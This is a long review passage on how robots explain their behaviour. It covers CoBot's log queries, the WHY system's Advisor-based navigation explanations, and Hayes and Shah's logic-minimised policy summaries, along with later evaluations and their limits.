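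In *Interpretability of a Service Robot*, Perera and Veloso (2018) changed the approach by letting CoBot ask users about phrases it didn't understand. The 2016 classifier had always picked a label, even when none fit well. The 2018 paper worked with questions about the time and distance of CoBot's past tasks, such as the farthest it had ever travelled to deliver a book. The robot translates a question like this into a search of its logs, here for the largest distance among book deliveries. When it can't connect a phrase to any operation or filter, it asks the user what the phrase means and stores the answer for next time.

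Perera and Veloso tested this on 133 questions from 20 people, which they labelled by hand. The robot started with no stored phrases, so at first it had to ask for help with everything. By the end it made fewer than two errors in every seven questions, counting each request for help as an error. They had expected the list of stored phrases to stop growing after the first few interactions, but its growth only slowed, because people kept coming up with new ways to say things. The earlier hope of a manageable set of keywords therefore looks somewhat optimistic.

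The researchers also wanted users to be able to check CoBot's answers. Asked for its shortest task, CoBot replies that it took 42 seconds and adds that it left office O713 at 1:41:01 pm, passed O711 at 1:41:16 and reached O706 at 1:41:43, so the listener can verify the duration. In another of the paper's examples, CoBot reports that it spent 2,163 seconds on 14 escort tasks, an average of 145.50 seconds each, but those figures give an average of 154.5.

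## WHY: a navigating robot that gives its reasons

CoBot could report how long a trip took, but no request in the verbalization space could get it to explain why it had turned left. *WHY* (Korpan, Epstein and colleagues, 2017), from the City University of New York, addresses that kind of question. It describes a program, also called WHY, that answers three questions about a robot's latest move: why the robot did that, why it didn't do something else, and how sure it is that the move was right.

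The robot's controller, SemaFORR, chooses its moves by adding up scores from small procedures, each with a purpose that can be stated in a few words. WHY takes those scores and turns the purposes into sentences, so it does not have to reconstruct the reasons afterwards.

### How SemaFORR chooses a move

SemaFORR steers a robot through a building without a map. It uses a range finder, which measures the distance to the nearest obstacle in many directions, and a model that it builds from the robot's trips. The model includes "regions" (circles of open floor), the exits through which the robot has left them, and "conveyors" (grid squares that earlier routes crossed most often). Unlike CoBot, SemaFORR doesn't need people to label any of this by hand, but without labels WHY can't name places such as the kitchen. Its sentences refer instead to "that wall" or "somewhere familiar".

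At each step the robot chooses among turns of different sizes or among forward moves of different lengths, including zero (waiting). Korpan and colleagues assess these options with procedures they call Advisors. Three are rules, which SemaFORR applies first. Victory sends the robot towards a target if nothing is in the way. AvoidWalls eliminates moves that end too close to an obstacle, and NotOpposite prevents the robot from turning back to its previous heading.

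If several moves remain, eleven other Advisors score each of them from 0 to 10. Greedy gives high scores to moves that end near the target, ElbowRoom to moves away from obstacles, and Explorer to moves towards unfamiliar places. Some Advisors use the learned model. Convey, for example, favours distant, well-used conveyors. SemaFORR adds up the scores with equal weights and takes the move with the highest total, breaking ties at random.

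### Turning scores into a reason

The paper works through an example with four Advisors and four possible moves. Move 4 is 1.6 metres forward:

| Advisor | Move 1 | Move 2 | Move 3 | Move 4 | t-support for move 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 1 | 10 | 1.49 |
| ElbowRoom | 0 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 0.71 |
| Convey | 2 | 0 | 10 | 2 | −0.34 |
| Explorer | 3 | 10 | 1 | 0 | −0.78 |
| Total | 5 | 19 | 21 | 22 | |

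Move 4 wins by one point. Greedy and ElbowRoom both gave it a 10, but ElbowRoom's scores for moves 2 and 3 were nearly as high, so they do less to explain why the robot chose move 4 in particular. WHY allows for this by converting each score into "t-support":

$$t_{ik}=\frac{c_{ik}-\bar c_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $c_{ik}$ is the score that Advisor $i$ gave move $k$, $\bar c_i$ is the average of that Advisor's scores, and $\sigma_i$ is their standard deviation, a measure of how spread out they are. Greedy's scores have an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 4.69, so its t-support for move 4 is 7 / 4.69 = 1.49. Fixed thresholds then determine the wording:

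| t-support | Wording |
|---|---|
| Above 1.5 | "really want" |
| Above 0.75, up to 1.5 | "want" |
| Above −0.75, up to 0.75 | Left out of the answer |
| Above −1.5, up to −0.75 | "don't want" |
| −1.5 or below | "really don't want" |

WHY puts objections before supporting reasons. In the example, the robot begins with Explorer's objection, "Although I don't want to go somewhere I've been". It then states its decision to move forward a lot and gives Greedy's reason, "I want to get close to our target".

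This answer uses the same numbers that selected the move, which is a strong form of faithfulness. But the thresholds lose information. The answer omits ElbowRoom's one-point preference, even though moves 3 and 4 would have tied at 12 points each without it.

The thresholds also give odd results when the rules leave only a few moves. With two moves left, the formula gives every Advisor whose two scores differ a t-support of plus or minus 0.71. WHY leaves out values that small, so under the published thresholds the robot would have no reasons to give. With four moves, t-support cannot exceed 1.5, which is too low for the phrase "really want." The strength of the robot's language therefore depends partly on how many alternatives it had.

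### Why not something else?

If the robot's companion asks why it didn't take move 2, WHY subtracts each Advisor's t-support for move 2 from its t-support for move 4 and keeps only differences larger than 1 in either direction. Greedy's t-support is 1.92 higher for move 4 and Explorer's is 2.22 higher for move 2, while the differences for ElbowRoom and Convey are under 0.5.

WHY also standardizes the totals, as it does the individual scores, and compares them. Move 4 leads move 2 by 0.38. WHY describes a lead of up to 0.75 as "slightly more", up to 1.5 as "more", and anything larger as "much more". The robot therefore answers that it thought about move 2, which "would let us go somewhere new", but felt "slightly more strongly" about move 4 because it gets them closer to the target.

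Answers are simpler when a rule excluded the alternative. In one example from the paper, the robot didn't move far forward "because the wall was in the way". WHY can also answer hypothetical questions about what the robot would do somewhere else, by having the Advisors score the moves from there.

### How sure is the robot?

For a move that a rule selected, the robot is always "highly confident". For the rest, WHY combines two quantities. The first is overall support, $T_k$, the standardized total from the previous comparison. The second, $G_k$, is supposed to measure agreement among the Advisors. If $p$ is the move's total as a share of the maximum possible, then

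$$G_k=2p(1-p),\qquad L_k=(0.5-G_k)\,T_k$$

where $L_k$ is the robot's confidence. A $G_k$ near 0 counts as agreement and a $G_k$ near 0.5 as disagreement. Each quantity has three levels:

| Quantity | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement ($G_k$) | Above 0.45: "My reasons conflict" | Above 0.25, up to 0.45: "I've only got a few reasons" | Up to 0.25: "I've got many reasons" |
| Overall support ($T_k$) | Up to 0.75: "don't really want" | Up to 1.5: "somewhat want" | Above 1.5: "really want" |
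| Confidence ($L_k$) | Up to 0.0375: "not" sure | Up to 0.375: "only somewhat" sure | Above 0.375: "really" sure |

Move 4 has 22 of 40 possible points, so $p$ is 0.55 and $G_k$ is 0.495. Its overall support is 0.66, which makes its confidence about 0.003. The robot answers, "I'm not sure about my decision because my reasons conflict", and adds that it doesn't really want this move more than any other.

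This makes up for a weakness in the first answer, which did not show that move 4 had won by a single point. Khan and colleagues' course-advice program had the same weakness but offered no second question to make up for it.

Unfortunately, $G_k$ depends only on the total, not on how the Advisors' scores differ. If all four Advisors had given move 4 a score of 5.5, the total would still be 22 and the robot would still report that its reasons conflict, even though the Advisors agreed. In *Planning and Explanations with a Learned Spatial Model*, Epstein and Korpan (2019) say that a value near 0.5 can also mean the lack of a strong opinion, but they kept the wording.

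Korpan and colleagues define the robot's confidence as how much it trusts the decision to help it reach the target. But their formula uses no data on how often similar decisions helped, and they don't test whether moves the robot was "really sure" about turned out better than the others.

### An evaluation without listeners

The team tested WHY in simulation, where a model of a commercial robot called Freight travelled to 230 destinations on one floor of a Hunter College building. WHY explained 107,902 decisions. The rules had made 22,982 of them, and the scoring Advisors had made the other 84,920. Each explanation took 2.52 milliseconds on average, fast enough for WHY to answer while the robot was moving.

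The answers averaged 6.21 on the Coleman–Liau index, which uses the length of a text's words and sentences to estimate the US school grade needed to read it. The index doesn't measure whether sentences make sense together, so Korpan and colleagues are too generous in concluding that a layperson should understand the answers readily. In one sample answer, the robot says it is moving forward partly because it really wants to go "to an area I've been to a lot" and partly because it really wants to go "somewhere new". Both can be true if, as in the 2019 version, Explorer favours places that the robot hasn't visited on the current trip, but a companion has no way of knowing that.

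When the scoring Advisors decided, the robot was not sure in 55% of decisions, only somewhat sure in 43% and really sure in 2.4%. Its reasons "conflicted" in 67% of these decisions, which under the formula means only that the chosen move's average score was between about 3.4 and 6.6 out of 10. A companion who kept asking would often hear doubt from a robot that may have been navigating well.

Korpan and colleagues chose the thresholds without human judges, by inspecting thousands of decisions and dividing the values as seemed appropriate. They call the resulting match between numbers and words "ad hoc". They planned to adjust it with human subjects and then test whether the explanations improved trust and understanding.

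Other researchers did test related explanations on people. Chen, Boggess and Feng (2020), in *Towards Transparent Robotic Planning via Contrastive Explanations*, used MDP policies to explain why a robot took one action instead of another. In their study of 100 people on Mechanical Turk, the explanations increased understanding and trust and reduced mental effort. This is encouraging for WHY's "why not" question, but the study didn't test WHY's thresholds or wording. The study design in *Tradeoff-Focused Contrastive Explanation for MDP Planning* (2020) would suit WHY well because it tests whether people can use an explanation to catch a bad choice. Participants had to decide whether a robot's navigation plan was the best one for their own priorities, and in half of the scenarios the robot had planned with different priorities.

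### Explaining a whole plan

The 2017 program explained one turn or forward move at a time, but a companion may be more curious about the route. *Toward Natural Explanations for a Robot's Navigation Plans* (Korpan and Epstein, 2018) added an answer to "Why does your plan go this way?" Its method, Why-Plan, assumes that the robot and the person have different objectives for a route. In the main example, the robot plans to avoid crowds, while the person wants the shortest path.

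Why-Plan computes the best route for each objective and then scores both routes on both objectives. The robot's route is 9.6 worse than the person's on length and 6,729 better on crowding. Thresholds turn these differences into words, and the robot concedes that there may be "a somewhat shorter way" but thinks its own is "a lot less crowded". (The published list of thresholds assigns "a bit" to the largest differences and "a lot" to the smallest, the reverse of this example and presumably a slip.)

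The person never states an objective, so Why-Plan has to be given one. It also assumes that the person and the robot know the same things about distances and crowds. If the person asks because they know a corridor is closed, the answer doesn't address their reason for asking. Korpan and Epstein recognize that a fuller system would have to look for such mismatches in knowledge.

Epstein and Korpan's 2019 version combined the two programs and could also answer "What makes your plan better than mine?" and "What's another way we could go?" By then SemaFORR had 21 scoring Advisors and three planners, one favouring regions, one hallways and one conveyors. Each planner calculated the cost of all three plans by its own standard, and SemaFORR chose the plan with the lowest combined cost.

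The plan explanations leave out this last step. If the robot chooses the hallway planner's route, it can say that the route is "a lot better at following hallways" than the shortest path. But it may have chosen that route over the other two candidates because the route also passed through convenient regions, which the explanation omits. Over 80 destinations, WHY produced 9,796 plan explanations in only 22 different wordings, compared with 15,254 wordings for explanations of the scoring Advisors' decisions.

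Epstein and Korpan again left tests with people to future work. Korpan's *Curriculum Vitae* (2024) lists a student project on the "Effectiveness of Explanations on Understanding Robot Behavior" that began that year, seven years after the first WHY paper.

### A controller built from reasons

WHY's explanations are easy to produce because SemaFORR's designers built it around reasons they could name. People still had to write each Advisor and a phrase for its purpose, but WHY could then take the reasons for a move directly from the Advisors' scores.

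A neural network that turns sensor readings straight into motor commands has no Greedy or Explorer. George Mason University's *Generating high-quality explanations for navigation in partially-revealed environments* (2021) makes the related point that learned controllers that don't explicitly reason about the future have difficulty communicating with people, who tend to plan in terms of what their actions will lead to. If such a network scored each possible move, WHY could still calculate how far the chosen move's score was ahead of the others, but it could not fill in the words after "because" or "although".

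Korpan and colleagues suggest running SemaFORR alongside a different controller. If that controller picked another move, WHY would cite whichever Advisors favoured it. WHY could then still produce explanations, but they would not be faithful to how the controller made its decision. Suppose a learned controller turns left because of a quirk in its training, and Greedy also favours left. WHY would report that the robot wanted to get close to the target, which played no part in the decision. Hayes and Shah, who also worked without access to a controller's inner workings, avoided attributing another system's motives to it by describing the situations in which it acts.

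It is unclear how much navigation performance SemaFORR gives up for its nameable parts. Adding more of them helped in the 2019 tests, where the full system travelled faster and reached 93.9% of its targets, compared with 89.4% for a version without the learned spatial model. But every version in the comparison was built from Advisors, so the tests don't show how SemaFORR would perform against a controller that had learned to navigate by itself.

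Stein, at George Mason, found a compromise in 2021. A neural network uses images to estimate quantities that people can name, such as the chance that exploring in some direction will lead to the goal. A planner uses these estimates to choose where to go, and the explanation describes how the estimates would have to change for the robot to behave differently. The stated reasons are again the ones the planner used, but the explanation doesn't cover what in the image led to the estimates.

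## Hayes and Shah: answering questions about a robot's controller

Hayes and Shah (2017), in *Improving Robot Controller Transparency Through Autonomous Policy Explanation*, wanted robots with any type of controller to answer their co-workers' questions. They argue that reading the code may not help a co-worker, particularly when statistical methods produced the controller. Their program instead records what the robot does and describes the situations in which the robot takes each action.

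Hayes and Shah start from a record of many moves and look for the conditions those moves had in common, whereas WHY started from the reasons for a single move. The record has the same form whether the controller is a neural network or a list of if-then rules, so their method works with either.

### From annotated code to a graph

A programmer annotates the robot's code to mark which functions are actions and which variables belong to the state. As the robot works, the annotated code logs the robot's states and actions. The log might show that the gripper was empty, the robot took a part from a conveyor, and the gripper was then full.

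The program builds a graph from the log. Each node is a state that the robot has been in, and each edge is an action that took it from one state to another. Counting the edges gives an estimate of the policy:

$$\hat P(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)}{N(s)}$$

Here $N(s)$ is the number of times the robot acted in state $s$, and $N(s,a)$ is the number of times it chose action $a$ there. If it acted in a state 20 times and chose to take a part 18 times, the estimated probability of taking a part in that state is 0.9. Counting where each action led gives the next-state probabilities in the same way. Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues call this kind of model a policy graph in *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024).

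The program learns only the graph. People write everything else, including the *communicable predicates* that provide the vocabulary for the answers. Each predicate is a true-or-false test on a state, paired with an English phrase for each result. For a robot that balances a pole, one test might be whether the pole's angle is below zero, with the phrases "the pole is leaning left" and "the pole is not leaning left". Like the labels on CoBot's map, the predicates limit the robot to mentioning things that people have named.

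The graph also contains no information about situations the robot hasn't encountered. If the conveyor never jammed while the program was logging, the graph can't show what the robot does in a jam, even if the robot's code states it explicitly.

### From a list of states to a sentence

The program answers a question in four stages. It first matches the question to a type it can handle and identifies the action or conditions the question mentions. It then finds the states in the graph that the question concerns. Next, it searches for a short combination of predicates that is true in those states and false in the others. Finally, it puts the phrases for those predicates into a template.

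The third stage is the difficult one. An invented example, much simpler than any of Hayes and Shah's robots, shows how it works. Suppose a robot takes parts from a conveyor belt and has three predicates: the belt is running ($R$), the robot has detected a part ($D$), and its gripper is empty ($E$). With 1 for true and 0 for false, each state becomes a row of three digits:

| $R$ | $D$ | $E$ | Action in the log |
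|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Takes a part |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | Takes a part |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | Waits |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | Waits |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | Puts a part down |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | Puts a part down |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | None: never observed |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | None: never observed |

Someone asks, "When do you take a part?" The first two rows are the relevant ones, and the program can write them out in full:

$$(R\land D\land E)\lor(\lnot R\land D\land E)$$

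The symbol $\land$ means "and", $\lor$ means "or" and $\lnot$ means "not". The formula is in *disjunctive normal form*, which means that it joins alternatives with "or", and each alternative is a list of conditions joined by "and". It is correct, but a robot that read it aloud would sound absurd. It would say, "I take a part when the belt is running and I have detected a part and my gripper is empty, or when the belt is not running and I have detected a part and my gripper is empty."

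Hayes and Shah shorten the formula with the Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical expressions. The algorithm relies on one fact about any two predicates $A$ and $B$:

$$(A\land B)\lor(A\land\lnot B)=A$$

If the robot acts when $A$ and $B$ are both true, and also when $A$ is true and $B$ is false, then $B$ makes no difference when $A$ is true. Quine–McCluskey finds pairs of rows that differ in exactly one column and merges each pair, putting a dash in that column. It repeats this with the merged rows until no more pairs can be merged. Finally, it chooses the smallest set of the resulting rows that covers all the original ones.

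In the example, rows 111 and 011 merge into –11, and the formula shrinks to $D\land E$. The robot can now answer, "I take a part when I have detected a part and my gripper is empty."

The answer to another question, "When do you put a part down?", depends on how the program treats the two combinations that the robot never encountered. If it excludes them from the description, rows 110 and 100 merge into 1–0, and the answer is "when the belt is running and my gripper is not empty". But the program could also count each unobserved row as inside or outside the description, whichever makes the formula shorter. All four rows with a full gripper then merge, and the answer becomes "when my gripper is not empty". This answer is simpler and may well be what the programmer intended, but it also implies that the robot would put a part down beside a stopped belt, and the log contains no evidence of that.

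Minimisation doesn't guarantee a short answer. In the worst case, an action depends on all the predicates and no two rows can be merged. With ten predicates, the shortest formula can then have 512 alternatives. Hayes and Shah's program doesn't return an answer that would be too long.

A program could also shorten an answer by letting it be slightly wrong, and Hayes and Shah distinguish two kinds of error. An answer overstates if it covers states in which the robot doesn't take the action (false positives), and understates if it misses states in which the robot does (false negatives). In the example, "I take a part when I have detected a part" overstates, because the robot doesn't take a part when its gripper is full. Adding "and the belt is running" to the correct answer would make it understate, because the robot also takes parts from a stopped belt.

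The two errors can have very different consequences. If a worker wants to know when an arm moves, an overstatement makes the worker more careful than necessary, but an understatement omits a situation in which the arm could hit someone.

### When, what and why not

The question "What will you do when…?" gives conditions and calls for an action as the answer, the reverse of "When do you…?" The program finds the observed states that meet those conditions and looks up the actions that the robot took in them. For example, someone might ask the conveyor robot what it will do when the belt is running and its gripper is empty. The log contains two such states, and the robot took a part in one and waited in the other. The person could not tell from a bare list of these actions which one to expect.

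A person asks "Why didn't you…?" when they expected a different action. The program compares the state in question with states in which the robot does take the expected action, and describes the difference. Suppose the belt is running, the robot has detected a part, and its gripper is full. This is state 110, and the robot takes parts in states 111 and 011. The shortest formula true of 110 and false of the other two is $\lnot E$, so the robot answers that it didn't take the part because its gripper is not empty.

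This answer is sensible but may not be faithful, because the controller may not use the condition that separates the two sets of states. If the conveyor also had a lamp that lit up whenever the robot's gripper was empty, and somebody had written a predicate for the lamp, the formulas "my gripper is not empty" and "the lamp is off" would be equally short and separate the states equally well. Nothing in Quine–McCluskey favors the one that appears in the controller's code.

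The same problem arose when Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, adapted the method to teams of robots on a simulated search and rescue mission. A drone and a ground robot had to cooperate to rescue a victim. Asked when the drone rescues the victim, a straightforward adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method answered that it does so when it detects the victim and the first ground robot "does not detect the fire", or when it detects the victim and that ground robot does not detect an obstacle. The fire and the obstacle are irrelevant to the rescue and appear in the answer only because they happened to help separate the recorded states. The answer also omits that a ground robot has to take part.

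### Three controllers

Hayes and Shah demonstrated their program on three tasks, each with a different type of controller. Two came from *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to rewards. One used the tabular version, which keeps a table with an entry for each action in each state, and the other used the deep version, which replaces the table with a neural network.

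| Task | Controller | Predicates | Possible combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery on a 4×4 grid | Tabular reinforcement learning | 9 | 512 |
| Balancing a pole on a moving cart | Neural network | 10 | 1,024 |
| Inspecting parts from a conveyor | Hand-written conditional logic | 6 | 64 |

For the delivery task, the program observed 250 actions. Even if the robot had been in a new state every time, it would have covered fewer than half of the 512 combinations. Many of the missing ones are probably impossible, since a robot can't be in two squares at once. But the program can't distinguish an impossible combination from a possible one it hasn't seen yet.

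Pole balancing is the best test of the claim that the method works for any controller. The network receives numbers and pushes the cart left or right, and none of its internal quantities has a name. With ten predicates, the program could still describe when the network pushes in each direction. The description doesn't depend on how the network works, so it would fit any other controller that pushed the same way in the recorded states.

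In the inspection task, Hayes and Shah deliberately introduced a fault in which a part was out of the robot's reach. Someone who sees a robot ignore a part might suspect the camera, the gripper, the conveyor or the program. Asking "Why didn't you…?" helps narrow down the cause. If one predicate tests for reach and the others have their usual values, reach is the only difference, so the answer has to mention it.

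If no predicate tested for reach, however, no formula could distinguish the robot's state from one in which it takes parts. Hayes and Shah knew the fault and supplied the predicates, so the demonstration is fair evidence that the program can report a fault its designers anticipated. It provides little evidence about faults that nobody anticipated, which take up the most time.

Hayes and Shah also compared the program's summaries with summaries written by experts. This comparison tests whether the program finds the conditions that a knowledgeable person would mention. It is more demanding than counting words, as Rosenthal and colleagues did for CoBot, or measuring reading level, as Korpan and colleagues did for WHY. But an expert knows what the robot is supposed to do and can include a condition because it matters, even if the log contains no case in which it was not met.

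### Why the inspection summary omits "part detected"

The program's summary of the inspection controller leaves out a condition most people would put first: that the robot has detected a part. One possible cause is how the program treats combinations it never observed.

The invented conveyor robot can be used to test this idea. Its log contained two states in which the robot waited because there was no part. Now suppose that the conveyor was always full during logging, so that neither state occurred. The remaining log looks like this:

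| Rows | Action in the log |
|---|---|
| 111, 011 | Takes a part |
| 110, 100 | Puts a part down |
| 101, 001, 010, 000 | None: never observed |

If the program may include unobserved rows in the description, the four rows with an empty gripper merge, and the summary becomes "I take a part when my gripper is empty," which omits the condition about detecting a part. If the program excludes unobserved rows, it cannot merge rows 101 and 001 with the others, and the condition stays.

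Unobserved combinations can therefore cause this omission if the program is free to either include or exclude them. Boggess and colleagues' version of the algorithm allows this, because it gives Quine–McCluskey one list of states to include and another of states to exclude, and leaves free any combination on neither list. The inspection task has 64 combinations, and a robot that repeats the same cycle is likely to encounter only a few of them.

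The condition would also have dropped out, under either treatment, if the robot had sometimes taken a part without registering it, perhaps because of an unreliable sensor. That seems less likely for a controller whose job is to inspect parts. Checking the log would settle the question. If the program was looking for an exact description, it would have kept the condition had there been even one state in which the robot waited for lack of a part while everything else in the summary was true. The omission suggests that the log contained no such state.

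Whether the omission matters depends on why the combination was missing. If the robot can only judge a part to be within reach after detecting it, then "within reach" already implies "detected", and leaving detection out doesn't change the summary's logical meaning. If the conveyor never ran empty during logging, the summary is wrong about what happens when it does. In either case, someone whose robot has a dirty camera can't learn from the summary that detection plays a role.

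A targeted question can recover the missing condition. Suppose the invented robot, with the shorter log, now stands at a running belt with an empty gripper and detects nothing. Its summary implies that it should take a part. If a co-worker asks why it didn't, the program compares 101 with 111 and 011, and the only one-condition formula that separates the first state from the other two is $\lnot D$. The robot replies that it has not detected a part. Hayes and Shah's targeted questions can therefore correct a general summary that rests on too few observations, but only if the co-worker first notices that something is wrong.

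### Can non-experts use the answers?

Hayes and Shah say that their system helps non-experts diagnose faults, but they did not run a user study. Their demonstrations show that the program can produce an answer containing the relevant condition. They do not show whether people can follow several conditions joined by "and" and "or", which experiments could test.

Boggess and colleagues tested answers of this kind on 116 people recruited through university mailing lists. Participants saw maps of search and rescue missions with the answers to "when", "why not" and "what" questions about the robots. Each participant answered six multiple-choice questions using the straightforward adaptation of Hayes and Shah's method and six using an improved version, and earned a bonus for correct answers. They averaged 2.3 out of 6 with the straightforward adaptation and 5.2 with the improved version. They also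 rated the improved version's answers higher on all seven scales, including satisfaction, completeness and trust.

With a score of 2.3, people who received the straightforward answers seem to have done no better than chance. In the sample questions that Boggess and colleagues published, the "when" and "why not" questions offer yes or no, and the "what" question has six options. If all the questions had these formats, someone who guessed at random would get about 2.3 right (half of the four yes-or-no questions, plus a sixth of the other two).

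Hayes and Shah designed the original method for one robot, and the questions here were about teamwork, so this result doesn't show how well the method works for its intended purpose. An answer that doesn't mention the ground robot can't help anyone work out whether a drone will manage a rescue alone. The improved version's high score is encouraging, but it only measures how well participants could read a logical statement and apply it to a picture. One sample question gives the conditions under which a robot rescues a victim, shows a map and asks whether the robot does so "based on the explanation". Participants did not have to notice a fault, decide what to ask, or find out why a real robot had stopped. The study also had no group without explanations.

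### The cost of more predicates

Each additional predicate doubles the number of possible combinations, and the work of minimising a formula grows even faster. Boggess and colleagues give an upper bound that is proportional to

$$\frac{3^n}{\ln n}$$

for $n$ true-or-false variables. For the six predicates of the inspection task this is about 400, and for the ten of the pole task about 26,000, which is nothing to a computer. For 30 predicates it is about 60 trillion. Hayes and Shah's examples were all small enough to hide the problem.

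The number of variables grows quickly for teams of robots, because each predicate applies to each robot separately. Three robots with six predicates each need 18 variables. Boggess and colleagues reduce this number by using knowledge about the task. For the question about rescuing the victim, the only relevant predicates are whether a robot has detected the victim and whether the rescue is complete. These two predicates give six variables for three robots, which lowers the bound from about 134 million to about 400.

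Their measured times for "when" questions show how suddenly the original approach becomes impractical:

| Task | Robots | Straightforward adaptation | With irrelevant predicates removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search and rescue | 3 | 72.4 ms | 1.2 ms |
| Search and rescue | 4 | No answer within an hour | 31.4 ms |
| Warehouse | 4 | 3.3 s | 82.7 ms |
| Warehouse | 19 | No answer within an hour | 3.9 s |

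Removing predicates also made many answers shorter. For the four warehouse robots, the number of alternatives fell from 12 to 5. The drone's answer no longer mentioned the fire or the obstacle, because the program could not use predicates unrelated to the rescue.

A similar filter might help a single robot, but someone has to supply the knowledge behind it. Boggess and colleagues specified which robots must cooperate on each task and which predicates are relevant to it. This adds to what people already have to write by hand. It also makes the method less independent of the controller, because the answers now depend on what people believe is relevant. If a fire really did influence a learned policy's rescues, the filter would hide that influence.

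### Who chooses the predicates?

The choice of predicates can determine whether the method can answer a question at all. Ericsson, the telecommunications company, has been interested in the method for several years. Iucci (2021) applied it to a module that reduces risk when people and robots work together, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Risk Mitigation in Human-Robot Collaboration Scenarios*. One of his supervisors at Ericsson later led a broader test, reported in *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (Terra, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026).

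Terra and colleagues tried Hayes and Shah's method on four controllers, including one that balances a pole. They used only one predicate for each quantity in the state, marking it as either "high" or "low". The pole task has four quantities (the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and angular speed), so there are 16 possible combinations. Over 10,000 recorded steps, all 16 combinations occurred with at least one action, and the method produced no explanation.

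The failure results from the minimisation. If the controller sometimes pushes left in each of the 16 rows, the answer to "When do you push left?" must include all of them. The rows then merge until every column contains a dash and no conditions remain, so the formula amounts to "always". The method failed for the same reason on a second task, in which an underpowered car has to build up speed to climb a hill.

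Hayes and Shah got an answer for pole balancing with ten predicates, so the method can handle the task. Predicates like "high" and "low" are too coarse on their own, because the sensible action depends on fine differences, such as whether a leaning pole is already swinging back. Adding predicates can solve this, but it also requires more computation and makes the answers longer.

Terra and colleagues replaced the minimisation with a method that tolerates exceptions. It groups similar states into clusters and keeps the most frequent states in each cluster, up to a chosen share such as 70%. It then reports only the predicates that have the same value in all the states it kept. The amount of computation grows linearly with the number of predicates instead of exponentially. A language model turns the user's question into a database query, but a template still produces the answer, because the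 language models they tested for writing answers left out some of the information.

They also measured overstatement and understatement by turning each set of explanations into rules, using the rules to predict the controller's recorded actions, and counting how often the predictions were right. In a spacecraft landing task, Hayes and Shah's method was right 43% of the time and the clustering method 41%, averaged across several settings. Hayes and Shah's explanations were much longer, averaging 57 conditions compared with 24. On a controller for the tilt of phone-mast antennas, both methods were right about 72% of the time. When only "high" and "low" were available, tolerating exceptions produced explanations where there had been none, but did not improve accuracy where both methods worked.

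Finer predicates raised accuracy more. When Terra and colleagues gave each quantity five levels instead of two, the average accuracy of the clustering method rose from 75% to 80%. For the car on the hill it reached 92%, and a controller that followed the extracted rules could sometimes get the car to the top. Rules can predict most decisions correctly and still miss the ones that keep the pole up. With two levels, the rules for the pole predicted 73% of the pushes, but a controller that followed them reached only about 17% of the best score recorded for the task.

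With five levels, the answers were longer, averaging about 20 conditions. In part of one answer, the antenna controller tilts an antenna upwards when interference is "below Medium", three other quantities and the current tilt are within stated ranges, and so on. This part covers 19% of the cases, and the answer then continues with an "or". An engineer at Ericsson may find such an answer useful, but a co-worker who wants to know why a robot has stopped probably would not.

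A program set the thresholds for these levels by training a small decision tree (a sequence of yes-or-no tests) for each quantity to find the values that best separate the controller's actions. This saves labour and predicts actions better than splitting each quantity at its median. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues caution that a decision tree may produce predicates such as "sugar_high" and "sugar_low" with an arbitrary boundary between them, and people may not know how to interpret either. Terra and colleagues warn that the boundary that best separates the actions may also differ from the one an expert uses. If an antenna expert calls a signal "high" above 13 decibels and the program sets the threshold at 10, the expert will misread the answer.

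Hand-written predicates therefore have an advantage that accuracy measurements don't capture. The person who chose how they divide the states can explain what each one means, even if the divisions are in the wrong places.

### Conditions without goals

Even with perfect predicates, Hayes and Shah's answers give the conditions for an action but not its purpose. For example, a robot might explain that it takes a part because it has detected one and its gripper is empty, without saying what the part is for. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues make this criticism of policy graphs in general. They write that the answers concern only the immediate choice, while people usually look for explanations in terms of goals.

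Their remedy keeps the graph and adds hypotheses about the controller's goals. The user proposes a goal, such as delivering soup in a simulated kitchen, and the program calculates from the observed behaviour how strongly the controller appears to intend that goal at each moment. The program can then answer "What do you want to do now?", "How do you plan to do it?" and "Why would you take this action at this state?" If no proposed goal fits part of the behaviour, the user can look at that part and suggest another goal.

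Like Hayes and Shah's method, this one needs only a record of actions and states, but its explanations are even harder to check. A user can confirm that a gripper was full when the robot ignored a part, but not that a neural network intended to deliver soup. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that attributing intentions to a controller may not be formally correct. They defend it as practical because people do it all the time, and they measure how reliably each goal predicts what happens next.

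Other researchers have changed the form of the description. Yuasa, Sreenivas and Tran (2025) consider existing explanations verbose and inconsistent. In *Neuro-Symbolic Generation of Explanations for Robot Policies with Weighted Signal Temporal Logic*, they describe a policy with a formula that can refer to time. For example, such a formula can require a robot to reach a shelf within ten seconds while always keeping clear of people, which no test on a single state can express.

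Hayes later moved towards giving reasons, in work with Luebbers, Tabrez and colleagues that treats justification as an important part of explaining a policy. A robot justifies a decision by giving reasons why it is right or reasonable, based on a snapshot of its own reasoning. They consider justification most necessary when a decision contradicts what the user expected, for example because the robot has received new information. People ask "Why didn't you…?" in the same situation, but answering with a justification requires access to the robot's reasoning, which the 2017 method was designed to do without.

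## Experiments on how much detail people want and can use

CoBot could describe the same trip in ten words or a hundred, and Terra and colleagues' antenna controller gave answers with about 20 conditions, but neither group tested how much a listener could take in. Most of the evidence on that comes from other experiments, including ones with direction-giving robots, simulated scouts, toy bricks, underwater vehicles and, in one of the most useful experiments, a music recommender.

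Some researchers measured preference by asking people which explanations they liked or how well they felt they understood. Others measured performance by testing, for example, whether people could predict a robot's path or put a brick in the right place. These measures can give different results because people often like explanations that don't help them much.

### Directions and routes

The 2016 CoBot paper cited a Microsoft field trial to support varying the detail along a route. In that trial, described in *Directions Robot* (Bohus, Saw and Horvitz, 2014), a small humanoid opposite the lifts in an office building told people how to reach rooms. During the second week it correctly started 235 conversations, in which people asked 154 questions about places in the building. It eventually gave the right directions for 83% of these questions. Only about 32 of the conversations clearly involved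 someone who needed to find a room, since many people were just trying out the robot.

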